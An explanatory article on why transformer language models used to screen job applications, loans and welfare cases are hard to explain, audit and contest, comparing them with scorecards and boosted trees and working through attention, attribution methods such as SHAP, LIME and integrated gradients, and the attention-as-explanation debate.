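# Explaining the decisions of transformer language models, and why text-based systems are hard to audit and contest

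## What do explaining, auditing and contesting a decision mean, and what is a transformer?

A transformer language model is a neural network that computes probabilities from text, such as the probability of each possible next word or of each label on a fixed list. Organisations use these models to sort job applications, case files, grant descriptions and other writing that staff would otherwise go through by hand. Engineers train a model on large amounts of text, and the result is a set of millions or billions of numbers rather than written rules. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain why a system like this produced a particular output. Auditors have the related but separate task of judging whether the system works acceptably over many cases, and courts have the task of judging whether one decision should stand.

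Suppose a woman applies for a job as a logistics manager. Her CV shows nine years in the trade, a team of twelve, and a gap from 2021 to 2023, when she looked after her father. The employer's software scores her application at 2.1 out of 5. Recruiters open only applications that score above 3, and she is rejected the next morning. She wants to know why, and whether the software got something in her CV wrong. Her lawyer wants to know what evidence would show that the decision was mistaken or unlawful, and who holds it. A regulator, who has to consider thousands of other applicants as well, wants to know how often the software misjudges people and whether it marks down women, carers, or anyone over fifty.

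In January 2026 two real applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, took much the same grievance to court when they sued Eightfold AI, a company that sells recruitment software. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that Eightfold runs applicants' data through its own large language model and ranks them from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", that employers often discard the low scorers before a human looks at them, and that applicants have no meaningful chance to review or dispute the result. Fortune (2026) compared their argument to the duty of credit rating agencies to tell people why a score went down. Eightfold rejects the comparison and, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), describes itself as a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports.

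### From text to a decision

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The figures in this walk-through come from the paper's base model, which is tiny by current standards, but the steps are broadly the same in later models.

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries for English and German together). It replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 512 numbers learned for that vocabulary entry during training. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the network would otherwise have no information about word order. The CV is now a table of numbers with one row per token.

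The table then goes through a stack of layers, six of them on the input side of the 2017 model. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's row by learned tables of weights. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the text by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for the token is the average of all the values, using those weights. In symbols:

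Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Suppose the CV contains the words "left to care for father", and that for the token "left" the scaled scores against "left", "care" and "father" are 0, 2 and 1 (these numbers are invented, and the other words are ignored). Softmax raises the constant e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output for "left" therefore comes mostly from "care", and later layers work with something closer to "left in order to care for someone" than to "left" alone.

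Each layer of the 2017 model runs eight of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. The layer joins their outputs and mixes them using another table of weights. A second step then processes each row separately. It expands the row to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Both steps add their result to the existing row instead of replacing it, so the row accumulates contributions from every layer.

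A transformer's final output depends on its task. In a classifier, a final set of weights turns one vector into a score for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "shortlist" scores 0.4 and "reject" scores 1.6, the probabilities are about 23% and 77%. In a model that generates text, the final step gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again to get the next. Neither output is a decision by itself, because the decision also depends on the cut-off of 3, which somebody at the employer chose and which is not part of the network.

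The network also has no entry for "career gap". The weights are the same for every document, so the ones that process the applicant's two years at home also process her postcode and another candidate's degree. A unit, meaning one number in one of these vectors, holds a running sum to which every earlier layer has contributed. By the last layer, the vector that started as "left" contains information from all over the CV. The effect of any particular weight on her score depends on all the other weights, and it will rarely be anything a recruiter would recognise as a reason. Researchers do, however, find patterns across many units that correspond to recognisable concepts.

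### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

An employer can get a hiring decision from a transformer in two ways, and each leaves different evidence for an investigator.

The older way is fine-tuning, and its standard example is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained this transformer to fill in words they had hidden at random in text from books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all. The smaller version has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million weights. To adapt it to a task, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples. BERT places a special token at the front of every text, and the output layer uses only that token's final vector as a summary of the whole. With two labels, "shortlist" and "reject", the new layer has 1,536 weights. But fine-tuning also adjusts the other 110 million, and if the labelled examples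 are a company's past hiring decisions, its recruiters' habits can end up spread across all of those weights.

The newer method leaves the weights unchanged. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights in 96 layers, and specified every task in ordinary text. They gave the model an instruction alone, with one worked example, or with typically 10 to 100 examples, and it continued the text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this in-context learning, or prompting. For the logistics job, the prompt might consist of the advertisement, an instruction to score the candidate from 0 to 5 against it, and the CV. The answer might be only "2.1", or "2.1" followed by a fluent paragraph about leadership experience. In 2020, prompting mostly gave weaker results than fine-tuning, but the general models of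 2026 are far stronger, so this is no longer much of a reason to avoid prompting.

Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Towards Transparent AI* that the two families also differ in attention, since BERT-type models use the words both before and after each token, while GPT-type models use only what came before. The difference in training material probably matters more to an investigator. A fine-tuned classifier is trained on a specific set of labelled cases, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which an auditor can ask to see. Brown and colleagues warned that a model fine-tuned on such narrow data may pick up accidental patterns in it. A prompted model has no hiring data of its own, and its criteria are written in readable English, but nothing guarantees that the score follows from them. Any accidental pattern now comes from a vast general corpus, and a manager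 who rewrites one sentence of the prompt changes the system for everyone who applies afterwards.

Both kinds are statistical models, since training estimates their weights from data and their outputs are probabilities. The common contrast between language models and "statistical classifiers" is therefore loose. It is more useful to compare language models with one kind of statistical classifier, the scorecard, which adds up weighted points for named fields such as income or missed payments. Someone has to choose and name those fields before building the scorecard, and a CV doesn't come with them already defined.

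### Explanations, faithful and plausible

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. Interpretability is broader. It is the degree to which a person can understand how the system works, though many researchers use the word interchangeably with "explainability". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of what goes on inside a model. An explanation can be a set of highlighted words, a free-text rationale, or a chain of reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and all of these leave something out.

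The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier work for the idea, including *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017). Herman separated "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader.

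Suppose the employer tells the applicant that she scored low because her CV shows limited leadership experience. This explanation is plausible, but if her score fell because of the two-year gap, it is unfaithful. She may then spend a year on management courses that do not improve her score, and her lawyer never learns that time spent on care work counted against her. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

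Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't spot unfaithful explanations by reading them, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions doesn't prove they are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer. This kind of usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is worth measuring, but it is separate from faithfulness.

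Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the words that an explanation marks as important should change the output.

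None of these assumptions is safe. Two recruiters can reject the same forty people for different reasons, and presumably two models can as well. The assumption that words contribute independently is hard to reconcile with attention, whose purpose is to combine them. The tests are also much better at catching an unfaithful explanation than at certifying a faithful one, because a single counterexample shows that an explanation is unfaithful, while proving it faithful would mean checking an enormous number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. They did not exempt designs that their makers call inherently interpretable. Their example was attention, which Vaswani and colleagues had suggested might make models easier to interpret, though later experiments cast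 doubt on that.

### Audit, contestation and recourse

An audit is a systematic check of a system by someone other than its builder, usually of its behaviour over many cases. The regulator might compare the scores of ten thousand past applicants by sex and age, or submit the logistics manager's CV twice, with and without the gap. Neither check requires explaining how the network arrived at a score, but both require access and agreement on what counts as "the system". That can be disputed well before anyone examines the reasons for a decision, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California in which applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replied in its November filings that the applicants are attacking three separate features, which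 two companies built and trained on different data and which each customer configures for itself. Workday also said there is no evidence that its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim.

To contest a past decision, a person affected by it argues that it was wrong and should be reversed. The applicant might argue that the software missed the team of twelve, or that a two-year absence for family care has no bearing on the job. She can do so only if she knows that a score existed and what went into it. Kistler and Bhaumik quote a similar point from a Senate report on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970: people who don't know that they lost a job because of a report about them have no chance to give their side.

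Offering recourse, by contrast, means treating the decision as correct and telling the person how they could get a different one next time, perhaps by earning a logistics certificate or spending another year in their job. Employers may well prefer to offer recourse because it doesn't require them to admit an error. If the software misread an application, though, the applicant is being advised on how to adapt to the software's mistake.

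A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, ideally the smallest such change, as Palikhe and colleagues put it. An example is "Without the gap, the score would have been 3.4." A counterfactual can serve recourse, but this one does not, because she cannot go back and fill in 2021. It can also help her contest the decision, but only alongside an argument that the gap should not have counted, which the counterfactual does not provide.

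The applicant, her lawyer and the regulator have three needs between them: to find errors in a system, to find bias across groups, and to overturn one decision. Evidence that meets one need can be nearly useless for another. If the software judges 95% of applicants correctly, an auditor may reasonably pass it, but it will still have misjudged 500 people out of 10,000, and nobody will know whether the logistics manager is among them. If it shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, a table of outcomes will show the difference, but even a perfectly faithful explanation of her own rejection might not. If she was rejected because a file converter dropped the second page of her CV, she can win her case with a copy of the text that reached the model, without having to explain how transformers work.

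## What can be checked in a scorecard that cannot be checked in a text model?

A scorecard's whole calculation can fit on one line. Suppose a lender estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan from three fields, with these made-up weights:

Log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.5 × recent moves − 0.4 × years in job

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that separate effects can be added together. A log-odds of s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a log-odds of 0 means 50%. The lender refuses anyone whose calculated risk is 50% or more.

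One applicant has three missed payments, one recent move and two years in her job. Her log-odds are −2 + 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.1, a risk of 52.5%, so the lender turns her down. She asks to see her file, finds that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake, and shows this with a bank statement. Subtracting 0.8 for that payment lowers her log-odds to −0.7 and her risk to 33%, so the lender accepts her.

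The inputs have names, so the applicant knew what to ask about. Each input also has a single meaning: a missed payment adds 0.8 for every applicant, whatever else is in the file. The contributions to her score are therefore exact, at 2.4 for the missed payments, 0.5 for the move and −0.8 for the job. The values describe facts outside the model, so she can use somebody else's records to prove them wrong. There are also very few changes to consider. If missed payments run from 0 to 12, moves from 0 to 5 and years in a job from 0 to 40, only 3,198 different applications are possible, and the lender could print its decision on every one. For this applicant, one fewer missed payment, one fewer move or one more year in the job would each have been enough to change the decision.

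Even here, the "main reason" for her refusal is less definite than the arithmetic. US lenders must give applicants the principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), allows more than one way of choosing them. A lender may compare her, field by field, with applicants who only just passed. Suppose they averaged three missed payments, one move and 2.5 years in their jobs. She does worse than them only on time in her job, so that is the main reason. Or the lender may compare her with all applicants, who might average one missed payment, one move and four years. Missed payments then put her 1.6 behind and her job only 0.8, so missed payments are the main reason, and this answer is also correct.

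### The same applicant in a letter

Suppose the lender instead asks for a letter, which a language model reads to estimate the applicant's risk. Developers are already working on language models for credit. *LendNova* (2026) presents one whose AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, is 3.63% below the industry baseline. In a letter of 300 tokens, the applicant writes that she fell behind three times last year, once when the bank was at fault, that she moved in with her sister in March, and that she has worked at the same depot for two years.

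A text model has no field for missed payments. It has tokens such as "three", which could also count children or years, and whose effect depends on the surrounding words. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot behave like a scorecard with fixed points for each token. Attention takes an average, and the average of identical values is the same however many there are. A scorecard that gives 0.8 points for each "late" would add 4 points for five repetitions, but the transformer in the proof gives the same output for five as for one.

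The proof leaves out position vectors, which could in principle let a model count, but in practice they didn't help much. Leemann and colleagues trained standard transformers, with position vectors, on artificial texts whose labels followed a simple sum of word weights. The outputs hardly changed when they fed in the word "perfect" over and over. Researchers can still compute approximate scores for words, and often do, but there is no exact breakdown into 2.4, 0.5 and −0.8 to find.

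Mistakes are also harder to correct in a text model. In the scorecard, the applicant replaced a 3 with a 2. The text model does not store the number of missed payments it took from her letter, if it took one at all. She can rewrite the sentence and resubmit the letter, but this changes the wording as well as the fact, and the wording also affects the result.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured those effects on 1,000 US consumer complaints about financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, which is sizeable given that the systems awarded money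 in only about one case in ten. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini granted money to some of the 36 versions and refused it to others. When given identical text a second time, GPT-4o-mini reached the same outcome in 97.2% of cases, whereas a scorecard would reach it every time.

Some of the rewrites altered a fact, but most of the disagreement remained when Priest excluded those that independent checkers had flagged. In the same experiment, changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, moved the outcome 49 to 387 times as much as the largest gap between styles. So a factual correction will usually affect the outcome, but the applicant can't be sure that the correction, rather than the new phrasing, changed the answer.

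The problem may be worse in hiring. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewording CVs without changing the candidates' competence reversed 29.6% of choices between pairs of candidates for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.4% for a Mistral model. The Llama model is small and old by late-2026 standards, and the best current models may well be more consistent. However, GPT-5-mini was less consistent than the older GPT-4o-mini, although the two were tested on different sets of rewrites.

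### Signals that nobody listed

"Recent moves" in the scorecard could be a proxy for being young or renting, and a regulator who reads the formula can object to it. A letter also contains proxies, but nobody has listed them. Earlier research reviewed in *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) used spelling errors, text length and emotional words in loan descriptions to predict default. A signature can be a proxy for race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that language models could infer Florida and North Carolina voters' self-reported race from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy, against 68.2% for a standard method that uses surname and address. Removing the name and city is not enough, because redaction tools do badly with indirect clues such as a landmark that gives away the city (*Beyond PII*, 2025).

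A model that can infer a trait does not necessarily use it in a decision. In Priest's experiment, text in the style of older, better-educated and higher-status writers got slightly more generous remedies, but every gap in the rate of monetary awards was under half a percentage point. For GPT-4o-mini, the education and status gaps were mainly associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, which no lender would include as fields on a form. An auditor has to think of such a signal before testing for it, for example by swapping the name.

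### Counting the possible changes

The letter also has far more possible variations than the form. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so replacing one of the letter's 300 tokens gives 300 × 49,999, or about 15 million, possible letters. Replacing two gives 44,850 pairs of positions times 49,999², or about 10¹⁴. A computer scoring a thousand letters a second would take a little over four hours to score the one-token changes and roughly 3,500 years to score the two-token changes.

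Nearly all of the letters counted are nonsense, with "depot" replaced by "giraffe" or by half a word. The count also misses most of the changes the applicant would want to try, such as a corrected sentence, because these usually involve many tokens at once. Even so, there are too many letters for anyone to establish, by trying them all, that a given edit is the smallest one that would have reversed the refusal. Faster search methods exist, but they don't guarantee that the edit they find is the smallest.

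How hard a decision is to explain depends on the type of model as well as the number of inputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs whose change would flip a decision. For a linear model with yes/no fields, this is easy even with thousands of fields. An auditor can rank the fields by how far each would push the score towards the other side, then flip them in that order until the decision changes. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that the search time of every known method grows explosively with the number of inputs in the worst case. The paper covers simple networks rather than transformers, but each layer of a transformer contains a network of that sort, so transformers are probably no easier.

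### Fields can be opaque too

Few of the best credit models are scorecards. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes gradient-boosted trees as dominant on credit benchmarks, by a margin that institutions don't want to give up. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) put tree ensembles in the same hard class as neural networks on the smallest-change problem. The problem becomes manageable if the number of trees is small and fixed, but the running time can grow as the number of end points in a tree raised to the power of the number of trees.

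From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, using a boosted model with 500 decision trees and 315 input fields. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), being male could raise one person's score and lower another's, because men and women went down different branches, where the trees tested different fields. The journalists started with a typical man at place 16,815 and changed his profile step by step into that of a struggling single mother. Changing the sex to female moved the profile 4,542 places closer to an investigation, and adding two children moved it another 2,134. In a model like this, making the same changes in another order could well give different numbers, so "female" has no exact contribution to the score, unlike a missed payment in a scorecard.

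Some fields had names but hardly any meaning. The system converted any caseworker's comment to a 1 and a blank to a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results". Half the people in the data had a 0 for native language, and the city could not explain what it meant. A layperson can at least read a letter, see what is wrong with it and suggest a better sentence, which she can't do with a column of codes.

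Named fields are also not much use to people who never see them. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that investigated the Rotterdam model with WIRED, spent nearly two years obtaining the material, and no other city or agency it approached was as open. In many places, even the list of input variables is secret, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

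Once Lighthouse Reports had the model, it could use the list of fields to run a test that has no equivalent for a letter. It made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. It ran the same kind of test on all 315 fields, which covered every input but not every combination. Boosted models can also be simpler than this one. Amsterdam later built a welfare model with 15 features, and Lighthouse Reports says its design puts explainability first.

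### What the form leaves out

A scorecard can also be fully checkable and still misdescribe the person. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which child-welfare caseworkers rate a family's risk factors from 0 to 5. More than 30 US states have adopted it. Caseworkers also write free-text notes on each case. Earlier researchers had coded the notes from 2,000 Washington cases into numbers, so Saxena and colleagues could compare the notes with the ratings.

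The notes and the form often disagreed. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases. For economic hardship the figure was 27.2%. Where the notes indicated no risk regarding the child's ability to protect itself, the form showed moderate or higher risk in 45.35% of cases. Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure WARM's accuracy, because the same caseworker produced both records and can use them to record different things. For example, a caseworker may rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but explain only in the notes that the child is no longer in danger because the main caregiver has acted to protect it.

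Saxena and colleagues also fitted a log-odds formula, much like the lender's, to predict the overall risk rating from the WARM fields. "Cooperation with agency" had the largest positive weight, 0.42 per point. A parent with a 4 can confirm that this adds 1.68 to her total. But she has no more to go on than a letter writer when checking whether 4 was the right number, because the caseworker chooses it without her input. The number may partly reflect how well the two of them got on.

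Free text can record information that a form has no field for. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) found that caseworkers' narratives, unlike risk assessments, record how uncertain a case is. Likewise, the loan applicant can explain in a letter that the bank lost a transfer, while the scorecard records only the number of missed payments.

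### Human readers

Before language models, loan officers read applicants' letters. They have no published list of inputs either, and nobody can directly check how much weight they gave the spelling. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons for a human decision to relate to factors the person actually reviewed, which in practice means relying heavily on that person's own account.

Human readers are also inconsistent. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered yes/no questions about whether patients needed care. Agreement among the students was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was usually lower than agreement among language models. Reading AI-written summaries of the cases also changed the students' recommendations more than the models'.

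People seem to be steadier on tone, however. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.11 points when the researchers made the patients' language more colourful. They then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewording. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and that of two other models fell by 13 to 14. This selection favours the physicians, but the models' answers still changed in response to rewordings that most of the physicians saw no reason to act on.

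How much an organisation loses by using a text model depends on what it used before. If the model replaces a loan officer, the lender loses a person who can answer questions but gains a system that can score the same letter a thousand times, with one word changed each time, without earlier attempts affecting the result. If it replaces a scorecard, the lender loses the named fields and the exact arithmetic.

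### Differences of kind and of degree

| | Scorecard | Boosted trees, 315 fields | Language model reading a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Short and complete | Long and complete | Only the text itself |
| Effect of one input | Same for everyone | Depends on other fields | Depends on other words |
| Exact contributions | Yes | No | No |
| Value used for a given fact | In a field | In a field | Not stored separately |
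| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy to find | Hard in the worst case | Hard in the worst case |

Only additive formulas, such as scorecards, give each input an exact contribution to the score. Boosted trees don't, and neither would a neural network that read only a tidy form. In these models, as in language models, an input's effect can also depend on the other inputs. Those are differences of kind, while the number of possible changes to the input is a matter of degree. A letter allows an enormous number, but even 315 fields allow too many to search exhaustively.

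Text input makes a model different in kind from a scorecard in two ways. A form has a finite list of inputs, so an auditor can test every one, but there is no complete list of the properties of a letter that might affect a score. A form also stores a value for each fact, and that value is true or false regardless of what the model does with it. The applicant's bank statement proved that the 3 should have been a 2, and the scorecard then showed that this error was the reason she was refused the loan. With the letter, the same statement proves what happened at the bank, but it doesn't show whether the model ever got the number wrong.

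## Do highlighted words show why a text model decided?

Feature attribution methods try to measure each word's share in the output, as a scorecard does for each named field. They give each word a number, which software usually displays as a highlight, such as green for words that raised the score and red for words that lowered it. In the logistics manager's CV, a recruiter might see "team of twelve" in green and "left to care for father" in red. The lender's arithmetic gives exact contributions, but a transformer has none to display, so each method has to define its own, and the definitions differ.

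### Scoring the words in "not bad"

Suppose a model that scores how positive a review is, from 0 to 1, gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.4 to "not", 0.1 to "bad" and 0.8 to the full review, "not bad". The model handles the negation well, and these four scores are a complete record of what it does with the two words.

The simplest method deletes a word and records how far the score falls:

Deletion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

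Deleting "not" lowers the model's score for the text from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" gets credit for 0.7. Deleting "bad" instead lowers it to 0.4, so "bad" gets credit for 0.4. These add up to 1.1, more than the whole score, because the effect requires both words and each gets credit for it.

Gradient methods ask how fast the score changes when a program nudges a word's vector slightly. The gradient, written ∇ₓᵢ f(x), is the slope of the score with respect to the vector xᵢ of word i. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a slope measures only how sensitive the model is at that position. To estimate what the word contributed, a program multiplies the slope by the vector itself:

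Gradient × input = ∇ₓᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

Calculating a slope requires values between "present" and "absent". Suppose the score varies smoothly as 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8nb, where n and b are the amounts of "not" and "bad", from 0 to 1. This formula gives the right score for all four texts. At the full review, the slope is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 for "bad". These match the deletion scores only because the formula is so simple. In a real network, a word that raised the score close to its maximum can still have a slope close to zero, because the score has levelled off there.

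Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by averaging the slopes along a path. The path runs in m small steps from a baseline b, such as an empty text, to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

As the input changes from the empty text to "not bad", the slope for "not" rises from −0.1 to 0.7 and averages 0.3. The slope for "bad" rises from −0.4 to 0.4 and averages 0.

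LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting random sets of words, running the model on each damaged copy, and fitting a small scorecard g to the results. The fitting minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z, with a cap on how many words g may use. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original text. If all four versions of the review count equally, the fitted points are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". If the weights are 1, ½ and ¼ for copies with no, one and two words missing, the points become 0.43 and 0.13. The user sets how quickly the weights fall, so "bad" can gain or lose importance without any change to the model. The fitted scorecard may not even reproduce the score it explains: with equal weights, it gives "not bad" 0.6 instead of 0.8. *Why Should You Trust My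 Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes with fitting these explanations.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into a widely used method called SHAP. The idea is to add the words one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that each word makes. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.1, and "bad" then adds 0.4. If "bad" comes first, it changes the score by −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.7. The averages are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". For a text with a set of words F, the general formula is

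φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per word, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions together. One condition is that the numbers add up to the model's score, as they do here (0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8). But a letter of 300 tokens has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, so programs must estimate the values from a sample of them. They also need something to put in place of a missing word, and Palikhe and colleagues note that there is no clear right choice. A common shortcut chooses the replacement as if each input were independent of the rest, even though words in a sentence depend on each other.

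| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gradient × input | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| LIME, closer copies count more | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from an empty text | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0 |

The table omits attention weights because they can't be calculated from the four scores. Each layer computes these softmax weights from its queries and keys, and a program reads them directly from the network. They are always positive, so they can't show whether "bad" raised or lowered the score.

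### What a reader would get wrong

A display based on Shapley values would show "not" in green and leave "bad" blank. Removing "bad" halves the score, but most readers would conclude from the display that it played no part. They might also conclude that "not" is a positive word for this model, although on its own it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4.

The calculation correctly gives "bad" a zero because the word lowers the score by 0.4 alone and raises it by 0.4 after "not", which averages to 0. The same thing could happen with "care" in the logistics manager's CV. If "care" lowers her score when it follows "left" but raises it in copies without "left", the two effects could cancel out, and her lawyer would see no highlight on the word that led to her rejection.

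A full account of the review needs a score for the pair as well as for each word, with −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.8 for having both. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledged that integrated gradients do not address such interactions. Sun describes newer methods that score pairs of tokens, for example a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. But even a short letter has tens of thousands of pairs, and phrases like "not at all bad" involve more than two words.

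### The attention debate

Before 2019, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations, because the network already computes them and they come as one number per word. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice using networks with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The texts included film reviews, news stories and hospital discharge notes. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different outputs.

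"Attention is not Explanation" found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. On a scale where 1 means that two methods rank the words identically and 0 means no relation, attention and gradients scored 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a much simpler network that processes each word separately, the film-review score was about 0.65. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but a very different set that highlighted "was" gave the same output of 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the output by just 0.006. The main exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words indicate the diagnosis.

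Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, one text at a time, into a network whose other parts had learned to work with the old ones, which did not show that any complete model would behave that way. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter made all the weights equal, accuracy (measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news stories. Where equal weights work almost as well as learned ones, shuffled weights can be expected to do so too.

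They then trained complete models to imitate the original outputs while using different attention weights. The models succeeded, although their weights could not differ from the originals as much as in the earlier experiment. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, that model reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitator. The original weights therefore did contain information about which words matter, but another model could produce nearly the same outputs with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations.

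The debate faded without being settled. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered would use attention, when gradient and deletion methods exist for that purpose. Those methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one step, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. This applies even more strongly to transformers, since even the small 2017 model has 48 sets of attention weights on its input side. A 2023 survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, still called the debate "unlikely to be resolved soon". For an auditor, though, it is fairly clear that a map of attention weights is not good evidence of why a model gave a particular output, even if the weights are far from random.

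### Testing highlights by deleting words

If attention is a poor explanation, researchers need some way to show that another method is better. The usual tests delete words and watch the output. DeYoung and colleagues built the standard versions into a 2020 benchmark called ERASER:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

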